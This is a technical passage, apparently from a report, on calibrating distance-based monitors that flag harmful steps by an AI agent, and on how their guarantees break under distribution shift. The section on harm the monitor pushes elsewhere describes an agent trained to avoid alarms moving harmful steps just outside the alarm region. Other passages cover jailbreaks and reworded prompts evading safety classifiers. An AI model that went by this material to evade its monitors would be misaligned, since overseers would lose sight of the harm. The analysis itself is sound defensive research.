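A small change in distances can greatly increase the miss rate if many harmful steps were only just inside the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.8, the miss rate is 5%, and 30% of harmful steps have distances between 1.6 and 1.8. Adding slightly more than 0.2 to the distance of every harmful step raises the miss rate to 35%. If the distances of harmless steps increase by the same amount, the ranking of harmful and harmless steps by distance does not change.

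*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case. Language models classified network traffic, and a conformal threshold decided which labels to keep as plausible. The threshold was set from the models' confidence on the original traffic and was meant to keep the right label 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, two of the models still ranked the right label first 77% to 78% of the time, but it never passed the threshold. An encoder update can have a similar effect on a distance threshold.

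### A limit on the loss

If a new harmful step is independent of the stored ones, the monitor's coverage can fall by at most $d$, the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new harms.

1. The 200 stored steps determine the alarm region $A$.
2. By the definition of total variation distance, the probability of falling inside $A$ can change by at most $d$, so $P_{\text{new}}(A)\ge P_{\text{old}}(A)-d$.
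3. Averaged over possible sets of stored steps, $P_{\text{old}}(A)$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\text{coverage after the shift}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-d .$$

*C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language model training, proves the same limit by pairing old cases with new ones so that the two are identical as often as possible. The two cases in a pair differ with probability $d$, and coverage can fall only when they differ.

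For example, suppose 20% of future harm is fraudulent payments unlike anything in the collection, and the other 80% is like the old harm. If the monitor catches none of the fraud, the miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. This is just under the formula's upper limit of 25% for $d$ = 0.2. If the monitor happened to catch half of the fraud, the miss rate would be 14%.

Feldman and colleagues use a looser limit for their nearest-neighbour monitor:

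$$\text{coverage after the shift}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2).$$

(Their theorem is printed with the inequality sign reversed, but the proof gives a lower limit on coverage.) They take it from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, who wanted a result that holds even when the cases depend on one another. Barber and colleagues compare the whole list of cases, stored and new, with the same list after the new case has swapped places with one of the stored cases. If such swaps would be hard to notice, the monitor loses little coverage. More exactly, the loss is at most

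$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i),$$

where $Z$ is the original list and $Z^i$ is the list after a swap with case $i$. When the cases are independent, a swap changes two positions in the list. The pairing argument makes both positions match with probability $(1-d)^2$, so the two lists differ with probability at most $1-(1-d)^2=2d-d^2$.

The table compares the limits for 200 examples and a 5% target when a share $d$ of future harm is of a new kind that never resembles the known kinds.

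| Share of new harm | Miss rate if none of it is caught | Simple limit | Limit used by Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 24% | 25% | 40.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55% | 79.6% |

For independent data, the company should use the simple limit, which is tighter than the general one whenever either is useful. The general limit helps when the stored cases depend on one another or come from a source that was already changing while the company collected them.

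### Large shifts in vectors, small shifts in scores

The total variation distance between old and new harmful embeddings can be close to 1 even when the monitor works almost as well as before. Suppose harmful vectors have 300 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an update to the agent's tools shifts the mean of every coordinate by 0.2. The total variation distance is only 0.08 for each coordinate alone, but it is 0.92 for the whole vector because the small differences add up. The simple limit then allows a miss rate of 97%.

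The distance from a new harmful step to a randomly chosen stored one hardly changes. Its average rises from about 24.5 to 24.7, an increase of a quarter of its standard deviation, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.1.

The derivation above also holds if $d$ compares the two distributions of scores, because the monitor uses only the scores. The resulting limit is never worse, since computing a score from a vector can only discard differences between the distributions. Barber and colleagues also prove their general result for scores and stress the same advantage.

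Feldman and colleagues suggest choosing an embedding that ignores whatever is likely to change. A drone monitor that uses only position isn't affected if the drone starts flying faster but still crashes in the same places. But if the discarded information was what separated harmful cases from harmless ones, the threshold has to be larger and false alarms increase.

Correia and Louizos call $d$ impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which can be estimated from samples and measures how far the old scores would have to move, on average, to match the new ones. Their main results limit the average change in coverage over all possible targets, so the change at a 5% target could be larger. One version needs labelled cases from after the shift, while another needs only unlabelled ones. The unlabelled version works because a classifier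 gives every possible label a score, and the unknown score of the right label must lie between the lowest and the highest. It doesn't carry over directly to the company's monitor, which gives each step a single distance and has no labels for which steps are harmful. If the company had 50 newly labelled harmful steps, it could learn more by counting how many raised no alarm.

### Missing examples cost more than outdated ones

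In the reverse of the payments example, some of the stored harm no longer happens. Suppose 40 of the 200 stored steps involve a calendar tool that the company has removed, and the other 160 are typical of future harm. The total variation distance is again 0.2, so the simple limit on the miss rate is still 25%, but the true limit is 6.25%. As with wrongly marked steps, the worst case is that every missed step belongs to the harm that still happens. If a share $t$ of the stored harm is out of date, the miss rate for the rest is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1-t)$. Barber and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each stored case can have its own degree of contamination.

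The same reasoning covers changes in how often each kind of harm occurs. If no kind becomes more than $c$ times as common as it was in the collection, the miss rate can't be more than $c$ times the target. In the earlier case, 4% of harmful steps were fraudulent payments, and the monitor missed all of them, along with 1% of the other harmful steps. If fraud triples to 12% of harmful steps, the limit is 15%, and the actual miss rate is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 12.9%.

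Feldman and colleagues show that, for such changes, $d$ is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in each kind's share. Here the share of fraud rises by 8 percentage points and the share of everything else falls by 8, so $d$ is at most 0.08 and the simple limit is 13%. The company can calculate both limits and use the smaller. For a kind of harm with no stored examples, $c$ is infinite, so the company can use only the simple limit.

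### A drone that meets different obstacles

Feldman and colleagues tested both situations with their simulated drone, in a room with four obstacles. Drones that started in the upper half of the room tended to hit the upper obstacles, and those that started in the lower half the lower ones. The researchers varied the mix of crashes by changing how often flights started in each half.

The researchers built monitors from 25 crashes with a 5% target, using the difference score. For some monitors, all the flights started in the lower half. For others, a quarter or half of the flights started in the upper half. They then tested each type of monitor on five mixes of starting positions, from all lower to all upper, using 100 test flights and ten repetitions.

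When the collection included crashes from both halves, the miss rate stayed close to 5% for every test mix, even if only a quarter of the collection's flights came from the upper half. With no flights from the upper half in the collection, the miss rate rose sharply as such flights became more common in the test.

The limit based on total variation distance $d$ was fairly tight for the monitors with no upper-half flights, but far too high for the others. If a quarter of the stored crashes and all of the test crashes came from the upper half, $d$ would be 0.75 and this limit would allow a miss rate of 80%. The rule about relative frequencies would allow at most 20%, because upper-half crashes would be four times as common as before. The measured rate was lower still, presumably because the monitor caught both kinds of crash about equally well.

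For the company, having a few examples of each kind of harm is therefore more useful than matching future frequencies exactly. However, a few examples may not be enough for a low miss rate on each kind. The drone's two kinds of crash were easy to cover because both were collisions with fixed obstacles in a nine-dimensional space, and two kinds of fraud could differ much more.

### Why no collection can cover every new harm

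A useful monitor can't flag everything, so some point $x$ lies outside its alarm region. If all future harm occurred at $x$, the monitor would miss all of it. Every useful monitor therefore has zero coverage against some distribution of harm.

To catch at least 95% of harm under every possible distribution of harm, a monitor has to raise an alarm with at least 95% probability at every point where harm might occur. If harm might occur anywhere, that includes every point where the agent does ordinary work, so the false-alarm rate is also at least 95%. This is true even if the alarm region is chosen at random or the rates are averaged over calibration sets.

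The earlier result about individual cases assumed that future harm came from the same distribution as the known examples. Here the distribution can change freely, so more old examples don't help. Barber and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on their own method, since nobody can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new case comes from a source that is nothing like the old data.

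Other scores also miss some new harms, but different ones. A harmless-only score misses harm that resembles everyday work, such as the spa booking for a pregnant client. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that an algorithm can learn to recognise data from unfamiliar sources, harmful or not, only when the distributions involved meet certain conditions.

To get a guarantee, the company has to assume something about future harm, for example that at most 10% of next year's harmful steps will be of an unseen kind and the rest will be like the old ones. The miss rate is then at most 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. The 10% is a judgement about how the agent's work will change, and the company can't use the conformal calculation to check it.

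### Measured losses

Experiments on real data have measured how much protection is lost, but few of them concern harm. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 85.2% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the same records into random order, the figure was 89.9%. The tests of driver alerts and drone monitors used shuffled data, so they couldn't have detected this kind of loss.

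Coverage fell further below its target with a change of place than with the passage of time. For the 2020 US presidential election, Barber and colleagues used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in the rest of the country. The target was again 90%, but coverage was 74.3% with one prediction method and 78.2% with another.

The loss of protection can also depend on the direction of the shift. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a threshold for deciding how much of a language model's reasoning to accept, with a 5% limit on the risk of accepting an error. When the threshold was calibrated on arithmetic problems and tested on school word problems, the risk was 14.8%. When it was calibrated on the word problems and tested on arithmetic, the risk stayed close to 5%, though nothing guaranteed this.

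In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a robot controller's embeddings to warn of failures before they happen. They set its threshold to limit both false alarms and late or missing warnings with high confidence. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every repetition for which the calibration data supported a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of such repetitions, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for the other monitors they tested.

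In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) calibrated the failure detector from *SAFE* under ordinary conditions, then tested it on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.41 with one controller and 0.75 with another. These scores are averages over many threshold settings, including some that nobody would use, and the thresholds were set to limit false alarms rather than misses. Even allowing for this, the detector wasn't much use in these tests, because an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, given that more than half of the runs failed.

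The largest losses come from language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless instructions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but detected between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from another source.

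A further test suggests that this happened because the classifiers had largely learned how the harmful requests in their training data were worded. The researchers had a language model replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When the language model also rephrased the requests, they flagged at most about 17%. A nearest-neighbour monitor doesn't learn a boundary as these classifiers do, but if its encoder puts a lot of weight on wording, harm from a new source could easily fall outside its alarm region. None of the classifiers had a threshold calibrated to limit misses, so their catch rates don't show how far a monitor calibrated to miss at most 5% of harms would exceed that limit on new ones.

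### When the definition of harm changes

The distribution of harm can change when the company redefines harm, even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose the company decides that sending client names to outside contractors now counts as harm. The logs already contained such steps, but the collection has none. If they make up 20% of harm under the new definition and the monitor catches none of them, the miss rate is 24%, as with the payments. Narrowing the definition is much safer. If the company stops counting a kind of step that made up 20% of the collection, the miss rate for the remaining harm is at most 6.25%.

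Two reviewers can also define harm differently at the same time. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate alarm region from each reviewer's examples and checking how well it covers the other's. Suppose a security reviewer and a lawyer have each marked 100 harmful steps. The security reviewer's region catches 95 of the lawyer's steps, but the lawyer's region catches only 70 of the security reviewer's. The security reviewer probably objects to some things that the lawyer accepts. The gap could also arise because they read different logs, so the company should have them both mark some of the same steps. With so few examples, a small gap, such as a result of 90 out of 100, could be due to chance.

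If each region covers the other reviewer's steps about as well as intended, the company can pool the examples. Otherwise, Feldman and colleagues recommend keeping both regions and raising an alarm when a step falls in either. The monitor then misses at most 5% of what each reviewer considers harmful, but raises more false alarms. If the company pools the examples anyway, half come from each reviewer, so by the rule about relative frequencies the monitor could miss up to 10% of what either reviewer considers harmful.

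### Harm that the monitor pushes elsewhere

The monitor can cause a shift if the agent changes its behaviour in response. For example, a designer might tell the agent to stay out of the alarm region, since most harm happens there. Feldman and colleagues tried this with the simulated drone. They built an alarm region from 25 crashes with a 10% target and gave it to the drone's controller, which plans its path several steps ahead. They flew 50 test flights with each of four modified controllers.

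| Controller | Flights that crashed |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Heavy penalty for entering the alarm region | 32% |
| Lighter penalty for entering the alarm region | 30% |
| Switches to the actions with the lowest predicted risk | 50% |
| Switches to a backup controller when an alarm is expected | 14% |

The region should have contained at least 90% of the original crashes on average. If avoiding it had prevented those crashes and changed nothing else, only about 5% of flights would still have crashed. About 30% did, so avoiding the region had probably moved most of the remaining crashes elsewhere rather than prevented them. The drone now took paths that it had never flown in the demonstrations and tended to hit the corners of obstacles just outside the alarm region. No warning system based on that region could have caught these crashes, because the controller avoided every point that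 would set off an alarm.

The controller that minimised predicted risk did hardly any better than the original. It relied on a model trained on the same few crashes, and the predicted risk stayed low even on flights that crashed. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the controller steered the drone into situations where the model's predictions were wrong.

The backup controller worked better because it left the original controller alone until an alarm was due. Until then, flights were exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the limit on missed warnings still held. The backup then steered the drone towards the nearest recorded safe flight that had never entered the alarm region. In a larger comparison, with 500 flights at each of ten target miss rates, the crash rate was roughly the target multiplied by the original crash rate. The other methods improved little or not at all as the target became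 stricter. The guarantee covers only the warning, not whether the backup can save the drone afterwards.

The researchers also used the backup method on a real drone. One of them watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example because the drone flew too close to a table or through a ladder. In 30 real flights, the modified controller avoided some of this behaviour and usually stayed out of the alarm region. The researchers attribute the occasional entries to differences between the simulator and the real drone. They don't report an unsafe-flight rate comparable to the 52%.

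The company would run into the same problem if it trained its agent to avoid alarms. Suppose the agent takes 20 harmful steps a week and the monitor misses one of them. If training removed the other 19, the monitor would miss every remaining harmful step, but the company would be much better off because there would be only one a week. If training instead replaced half of the 19 with harmful steps outside the alarm region and removed the rest, the monitor would miss about ten a week. The monitor would raise no true alarms in either case, so the company would have to review a random sample of steps that raised no alarm to tell the two outcomes apart.

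The monitor can also bias which new examples are collected. If reviewers look only at steps that raised an alarm, every new example will be inside the alarm region. If a company then replaced its old examples with these and recalibrated, the 5% limit on missed harm would apply only to the kind of harm that the first monitor caught. If that was 95% of all harm, the new monitor would be guaranteed to catch only 95% of 95%, or about 90%.

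People who choose their inputs in response to the monitor break exchangeability as well, so the limit on misses doesn't cover deliberate evasion.

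## Can the guarantee be restored after a shift?

The company can restore the 5% limit after a shift only by collecting new harmful steps and recalibrating, or by assuming something about how harm has changed. Most published methods rely on an assumption because labelled harmful cases are scarce. Some of these assumptions are reasonable for a harm monitor, but others require information that only labels can supply.

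### Reweighting the known examples

Suppose 20 of the company's 100 calibration steps are payments and the other 80 are file and email work. The agent's job then changes, and payments rise from 20% to 50% of all harmful steps, although harmful payments look the same as before. The calibration set still covers the right kinds of harm, but payments are now underrepresented. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the proportions by weighting the calibration cases.

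The weight $w(x)$ is the likelihood ratio, the density of new harm at $x$ divided by the density of old harm there. Here it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for payments and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for everything else. Each calibration case $i$, and the new case $x$, then counts for a share of the total weight:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the smallest $r$ for which the calibration cases with scores up to $r$ have a combined share of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If all the weights are equal, every share is $1/(n+1)$ and the rule gives the usual threshold.

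Suppose the eight calibration steps farthest from the reference examples are all payments.

1. The ordinary threshold, the 96th smallest distance, leaves out four payments. The monitor therefore misses about 20% of harmful payments and hardly anything else. That was about 4% of all harm before the change and is about 10% now.
2. When a new payment arrives, the total weight is 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 102.5. At most 5% of this, or 5.125, may lie beyond the threshold.
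3. The rule counts the new step's own weight of 2.5 as beyond the threshold. That leaves room for one calibration payment but not two.
4. The threshold therefore rises to the 99th smallest distance. The same calculation for a new file or email step gives the same result.

With the correct weights, the monitor again misses at most 5% of harmful steps on average. The proof is a weighted version of the rank argument. If we saw the 101 harmful vectors without knowing which was new, each vector's chance of being the new one would be proportional to its weight, instead of 1 in 101. The weights also work with leave-one-out distances, by the same argument as for the unweighted threshold.

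Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, since a few heavily weighted cases now determine the threshold. This loss is commonly measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is 64 for the company's 100 steps. Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted records but 82.2% of records chosen to have a different mix of conditions. The correct weights restored average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one calibration set to the next, about as much as it would have with an unweighted set of the effective sample size.

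The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that aiming for a stricter target gives a limit that holds with high confidence for the particular calibration set in use. The target may need to be much stricter if the proof uses only the largest weight. In one of the paper's examples, a small group of cases becomes 21 times as common while the rest hardly change. Bounds of that type then treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, so the company's 100 steps would count as fewer than five.

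Weighting also fails gradually as examples become scarce. If only one of the 100 calibration steps were a payment, and payments rose from 1% to 50% of harm, each payment would have a weight of 50. A new payment would then account for a third of the total weight, far more than the 5% allowed beyond the threshold, so the monitor would have to flag every payment. With no stored payments, the likelihood ratio is infinite and there is no calibration case to which the payments' weight can be assigned. The theorem excludes this situation by requiring that new cases occur only where old ones could have occurred. The company can still flag every use of the payment tool, because it can recognise the tool, but it can't do this for a new kind of harm it can't recognise.

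### What unlabelled traffic can reveal

In the payments example, the company knew the new proportions. Usually it would have to estimate the weights, which Tibshirani and colleagues do without labels by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case the probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, up to a constant that cancels. On the wing data, which had only five input variables, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage with either of two types of classifier.

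The weights should describe harmful steps, but the company's unlabelled traffic is nearly all harmless. For the traffic to give the right weights, a step with a given vector must be exactly as likely to be harmful as before, a condition called covariate shift. The density of harm at $x$ is then the density of traffic at $x$ times a fixed probability, which cancels in the ratio. The condition would hold if the agent simply handled more payments and the same fraction of them went wrong.

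The condition fails if new approval rules prevent most payment fraud. Payments would then make up more of the traffic but not more of the harm, and the weights would rise when they shouldn't. The condition also fails if attackers switch to a new trick. At a base rate of 0.2%, only 20 of the company's 10,000 weekly steps are harmful, so even if all 20 changed, a classifier comparing the two weeks would find almost no difference. It would give every stored example about the same weight, however many harmful steps the monitor now missed.

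### When the estimated weights collapse

Embeddings make the estimation harder. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests the method on four classifiers that label prompts safe or unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models whose embeddings have 768 numbers, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are large ones with 4,096 and 3,584. The paper uses a conformal threshold to choose which of the two labels to keep as plausible for each prompt. Coverage is the share of prompts whose correct label is kept, and the target is 90%. The shifted prompts include jailbreaks from public collections and harmful prompts reworded by a language model.

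| Classifier | Before the shift | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, weighted | Reworded | Reworded, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Weighting helped DeBERTa but did little for the other three. For those three, the classifier used to estimate the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It classified every calibration prompt as old with such high confidence that each received the smallest weight Leong allowed, 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting. The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, was also absent, because equal weights gave the maximum of 300 out of 300. Some of the small gains came from the program giving every new prompt a weight of 1, which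 made the threshold slightly more cautious.

The number of dimensions is part of the explanation. In general, a linear classifier can separate any two groups that together have no more points than the space has dimensions, even if both come from the same source. Leong split unshifted Text-Moderation embeddings at random into groups of 300 and 200. A classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the points used to train it, but did no better than chance on other points. DeBERTa's embeddings have the same dimension and didn't collapse in this test, so dimension can't be the whole explanation.

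After Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, weighting raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights did at 128. Leong measured the recovery in coverage only for jailbreaks.

The coverage figures are seriously confounded because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted prompts were harmful, so the correct label changed along with the prompts. A threshold calibrated on harmless cases doesn't limit errors on harmful ones even without a shift. The falls in the table therefore don't show how much coverage a monitor calibrated on harmful examples would lose, and the recoveries are hard to interpret for the same reason. Keeping both labels is an easy way to get high coverage, and Leong didn't measure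 how often the classifiers did this. The collapse is better evidence because estimating the weights involves only embeddings, although the contrast between harmless and harmful prompts probably made the embeddings easier to separate.

A company with thousands of old and new steps could avoid the overfitting by training the classifier on all of them. It could also weight its examples by the tool the agent used instead of by embeddings, as in the payments example, provided that harmful steps with each tool still look the same. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the ratio for one simple variable is enough if the shift begins in that variable and everything else follows from it. The company would still need to know each tool's share of harmful steps rather than its share of traffic.

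### Unknown mixtures of known kinds of harm

The company doesn't need to know those shares if it calibrates each known kind of harm separately, as described earlier, and uses the largest of the resulting thresholds for every step. A 5% limit on each kind also holds for any mixture of them. In the payments example, the threshold for the 20 payments is the largest payment distance, and the threshold for the 80 other steps is their 77th smallest distance. The company would use the largest payment distance, which is only slightly more cautious than the weighted threshold.

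However, a single kind with scattered examples can set a large threshold for everything. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, try to be less cautious. They train a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to, with probabilities $\hat\lambda_1,\dots,\hat\lambda_K$, and use the smallest threshold $r$ for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(r)}{n_k+1}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

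Here group $k$ has $n_k$ calibration cases, of which $m_k(r)$ have scores up to $r$. If a step looks 80% likely to be email work and 20% likely to be a payment, the threshold depends mostly on the email examples. The limit holds if, within each mixture that might occur, the estimated probabilities are right on average among cases given the same estimate. Another version averages the probabilities over a batch of unlabelled new cases, and then they need to be right only on average over each mixture.

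Wang and colleagues tested their two methods on 100 random mixtures of photographs from 26 groups of objects, aiming for 95% coverage. Both methods stayed close to the target, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures and the largest-threshold method was far above the target. For the company, averaging over a batch has the same flaw as estimated weights, because a batch of new steps reflects the mixture of groups in all work, not in harmful steps. Classifying each step separately avoids this flaw, but the probabilities have to be accurate for harmful steps in particular.

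A third version needs no group labels. It keeps only the calibration cases whose embeddings are most similar to the new case, in some tests the top 10%, and gives more weight to the more similar ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on a problem much like the company's, in which a monitor had to flag a language model's wrong answers to trivia questions and school mathematics problems. They calibrated the monitor only on wrong answers. On average, this method and ordinary calibration both caught about the intended share of wrong answers, but similarity weighting made that share vary less between mixtures of trivia and mathematics. Different kinds of office harm may not be as easy to tell apart by embedding as trivia and mathematics are.

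This version has no proof, and its weakness matters most for new harm. Because the weights always add up to one, a step that resembles nothing in the collection still gets a threshold from the closest examples, however different they are. The method also needs plenty of data, because the new step is always most similar to itself. With a 5% target, if the company keeps only ten examples, the new step has at least 1/11 of the weight and the alarm is always on. Keeping the top 10% therefore takes at least 190 calibration steps.

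### Thresholds for a bounded shift

The company can also choose a limit on the shift in advance and calibrate for the worst case within it. The limits on the loss derived earlier give the stricter target directly. If the shift can add at most $d$ to the miss rate, the company calibrates for $\varepsilon-d$, and if it can multiply the miss rate by at most $c$, the company calibrates for $\varepsilon/c$. For a final limit of 5%:

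| Assumption about future harm | Calibrate for | Fewest examples |
|---|---|---|
| No known kind becomes more than twice as common | 2.5% | 39 |
| No known kind becomes more than ten times as common | 0.5% | 199 |
| At most 3% is of a new kind | 2% | 49 |
| 5% or more may be of a new kind | not possible | none is enough |

The company can achieve the first three rows without data from after the shift. The last row is a barrier. If 5% of future harm may be of a kind that the monitor never catches, the guarantee allows no misses of known harm, so the alarm has to be always on.

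More refined methods focus on the shifts that would damage the monitor. Wang and colleagues describe one, by Cauchois and others, that estimates which shifts would make scores large and guarantees coverage under those shifts. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that worst-case methods make predictions too vague to be useful. For a harm monitor, the equivalent problem is a high false-alarm rate.

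### Methods based on optimal transport

Xu and colleagues start from the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the old and new scores. They show that coverage can change by at most

$$\sqrt{2LW},$$

where $L$ is the highest density of the calibration scores. Suppose the company's distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that $L=0.5$. If they would have to move by only 0.02 on average to match the new distances, the formula still allows a loss of 14 percentage points, because all the movement might happen near the threshold.

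Xu and colleagues therefore try to shrink $W$. They split it into a part caused by changes in the inputs, which weighting can reduce, and a part caused by changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which they reduce while training the model. They tested this on six data sets where the model predicted a number and the test data were an unknown mixture of the training sources. The average gap between actual and intended coverage was 3.2 percentage points, and the intervals were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. That gap may be acceptable for traffic forecasts, but if coverage fell short by 3.2 points, the company's 5% limit would become 8.2%.

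Correia and Louizos choose weights from unlabelled data by adjusting them step by step to minimise their own transport bound, instead of estimating a likelihood ratio. Their hardest test used photographs damaged by noise, fog and other effects at the highest of five levels, with 1,000 possible labels and a target of 90%.

| Weights | Coverage | Labels kept per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 3 |
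| Estimated likelihood ratio | 48.2% | 29 |
| Transport, two versions | 74.7% and 84.0% | 151 and 265 |
| Best possible, using the true labels | 89.7% | 339 |

The transport weights recovered most of the lost coverage using 300 unlabelled photographs, and smaller samples also helped. But restoring coverage can require keeping many labels. In the last row, the model had become so unreliable on these photographs that even a perfect threshold kept a third of all labels. Correia and Louizos also warn that their weights can make coverage worse if there was little or no shift, so users should check for a shift first.

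As explained earlier, the unlabelled method relies on scores for every possible label, which the company's monitor doesn't have.

### Adjusting the threshold as results arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It corrects the threshold after each error. Applied to the company's monitor, it would work like this. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the miss rate for which the monitor is calibrated when harmful step $t$ arrives, and let $e_t$ be 1 if it misses that step and 0 if it catches it. Then

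$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the corrections. With a 5% target and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\varepsilon_t$ by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the alarm region, and a catch raises it by 0.05 points. Nineteen catches cancel one miss. If $\varepsilon_t$ falls below zero, the alarm stays on for every step until enough catches have raised it again.

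This gives a guarantee for any sequence of harmful steps, even a deliberately chosen one. Adding up the corrections over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_{T+1}}{\gamma T}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_1+\gamma}{\gamma T},$$

because $\varepsilon_t$ can never fall below $-\gamma$. If the company starts at 5%, the right-hand side is $6/T$. After 200 harmful steps, which is ten weeks at 20 a week, the share missed is at most 8%, and after 600 it is at most 6%.

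The guarantee covers only the long-run share of harmful steps that the monitor misses. The monitor can still miss a run of harmful steps at the start of every shift and then flag everything for a period. The guarantee also requires the company to find out about each harmful step, including the ones the monitor missed.

If reviewers look only at flagged steps, the method makes detection worse. Every harmful step they see has been caught, so $\varepsilon_t$ only goes up. After 100 catches, which takes between five and six weeks, it has risen from 5% to 10%. It keeps rising and the alarm region keeps shrinking, while the company's records show no misses.

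### Detecting that a shift has happened

A company that can't correct for a shift may still want to know about it. Conformal test martingales turn this into a betting game. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Each new case gets a conformal p-value from its rank among the earlier ones, with ties broken at random, and the bettor's money is multiplied by

$$1+b\,(p-0.5),$$

where the bettor chooses $b$ as −1, 0 or 1 before seeing $p$. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and don't depend on one another, so no strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching $c$ units is then at most $1/c$. The company can raise a shift alarm at 100 units, and the probability that it ever does so without a shift is at most 1%, however long it watches.

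Suppose new harmful steps start to lie unusually far from the references, so that their p-values are about 0.1. A bettor who has chosen $b=-1$ multiplies the money by 1.4 each time and passes 100 units after 14 steps.

An ordinary martingale also reacts to changes that do no damage. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. The model may work as well as before if the patients become slightly younger, but it needs retraining if a new strain of microbe affects children severely. The method runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, using a nearest-neighbour score, and when it detects a change, the program starts reweighting the calibration data. The other uses the true outcomes and raises the alarm only if the reweighted data still don't fit. If the second raises the alarm when the first has detected no change, the relation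 between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

On a set of medical spending records, a harmless change in the inputs triggered an alarm from the ordinary martingale but not from the weighted one. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted method took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect it, depending on which of three data sets was used. A method that tracked the error rate directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues had the true outcome of every case. For the company, a delay of 116 to 190 harmful steps would mean six to ten weeks, if it found them all.

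Detectors that watch unlabelled scores are faster, but they detect changes in the distribution of scores. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with an earlier reference set and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The detector raised an alarm in all 800 test runs. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change raised none. With the window of 100 scores, these alarms came about 40 prompts after the change on average. But each test switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, about 20% of them had to change before the detector detected the change in at least 80% of runs. A change in the company's harmful steps would affect at most 0.2% of its traffic.

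Changes in harmless traffic are much easier to detect than changes in harm, so they cause most of the alarms. Leong first set the detector's threshold on prompts from a single source. When the harmless traffic also included ordinary chat, code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. An alarm that traffic has changed is a good reason to start looking for new harm, but the absence of one is weak evidence that harm hasn't changed.

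### What an audit costs

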